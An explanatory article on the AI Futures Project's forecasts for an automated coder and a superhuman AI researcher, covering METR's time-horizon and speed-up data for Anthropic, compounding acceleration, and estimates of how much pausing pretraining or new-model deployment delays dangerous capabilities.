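The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather have the AI working without people than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A further milestone is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

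The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. About three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

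A few inputs account for much of that shift. The model extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached the task length thought necessary for an automated coder. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and reduced the required task length from three years of work to one. Ten doublings, for example, take 55 months at the slower rate and 40 at the faster one. Reducing the required task length brings the date forward by another six months at the faster rate.

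Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, so in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added other forecasting methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtracted 1 from the speed-up, because a speed-up of 1 means no help, and assumed that the remainder would keep doubling at a steady rate. The new methods changed their forecast dates only slightly.

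METR's assessment of Anthropic changed them much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, the group calculates that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It then uses several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

| Method | Date |
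|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson | 2027, if software alone can sustain an explosion |
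| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | Median of February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI would outperform top experts before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

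Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because several of them start from the same company's figures. If Anthropic's acceleration was smaller than METR estimates, or AI caused less of it, several forecast dates would all move later. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, its contribution could be from 1.24-fold to 2.6-fold.

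The group also admits that, less than three months earlier, even the version of its model with Kokotajlo's assumptions gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The February 2027 date therefore comes from a small and unusual share of the model's runs. When the group also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because the runs it had kept before adding this requirement typically showed faster growth. The model probably has something wrong with it, since it gave such a low probability to what seems to have happened, but the group had reached no firm conclusion about what.

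### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra argued similarly on 6 November that as AI improves, it speeds up the researchers who improve it, so a given amount of progress takes less and less time. If this acceleration compounds, she says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simple calculation shows how several years of progress could fit into one. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the speed doubles again after each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The first year's worth takes six months, the second takes three months, and the third takes six weeks. Five years' worth takes just under twelve months. If the speed rose by only 20% each time, the same amount of progress would take about 22 months. If it stayed at twice the old pace, it would take 30 months.

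METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress, so they can't yet distinguish well between these cases. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the general point that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, however, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

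The date of the first superhuman AI researcher and the speed of progress afterwards depend on different assumptions. The date depends mainly on how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI and whether that acceleration continues. The value of r makes little difference to a straight-line extrapolation, which assumes no further acceleration, but r and σ matter far more once AI can do all the research. A forecaster who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could still expect only a modest speed-up afterwards if they think labour can't replace large experiments, or much faster progress if they think AI can learn mostly from small ones.

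These assumptions also affect how much time a company gains by slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company was delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is so short because the company's other research continues to produce better methods during those six weeks.

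Waiting before using each new model for AI research would have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic waited 14 days with every new model, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that outdoes top experts by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In his forecasting model, most of the speed comes from using each new AI system to improve the next. If progress depended mainly on large training runs, delaying one would lose much more time.
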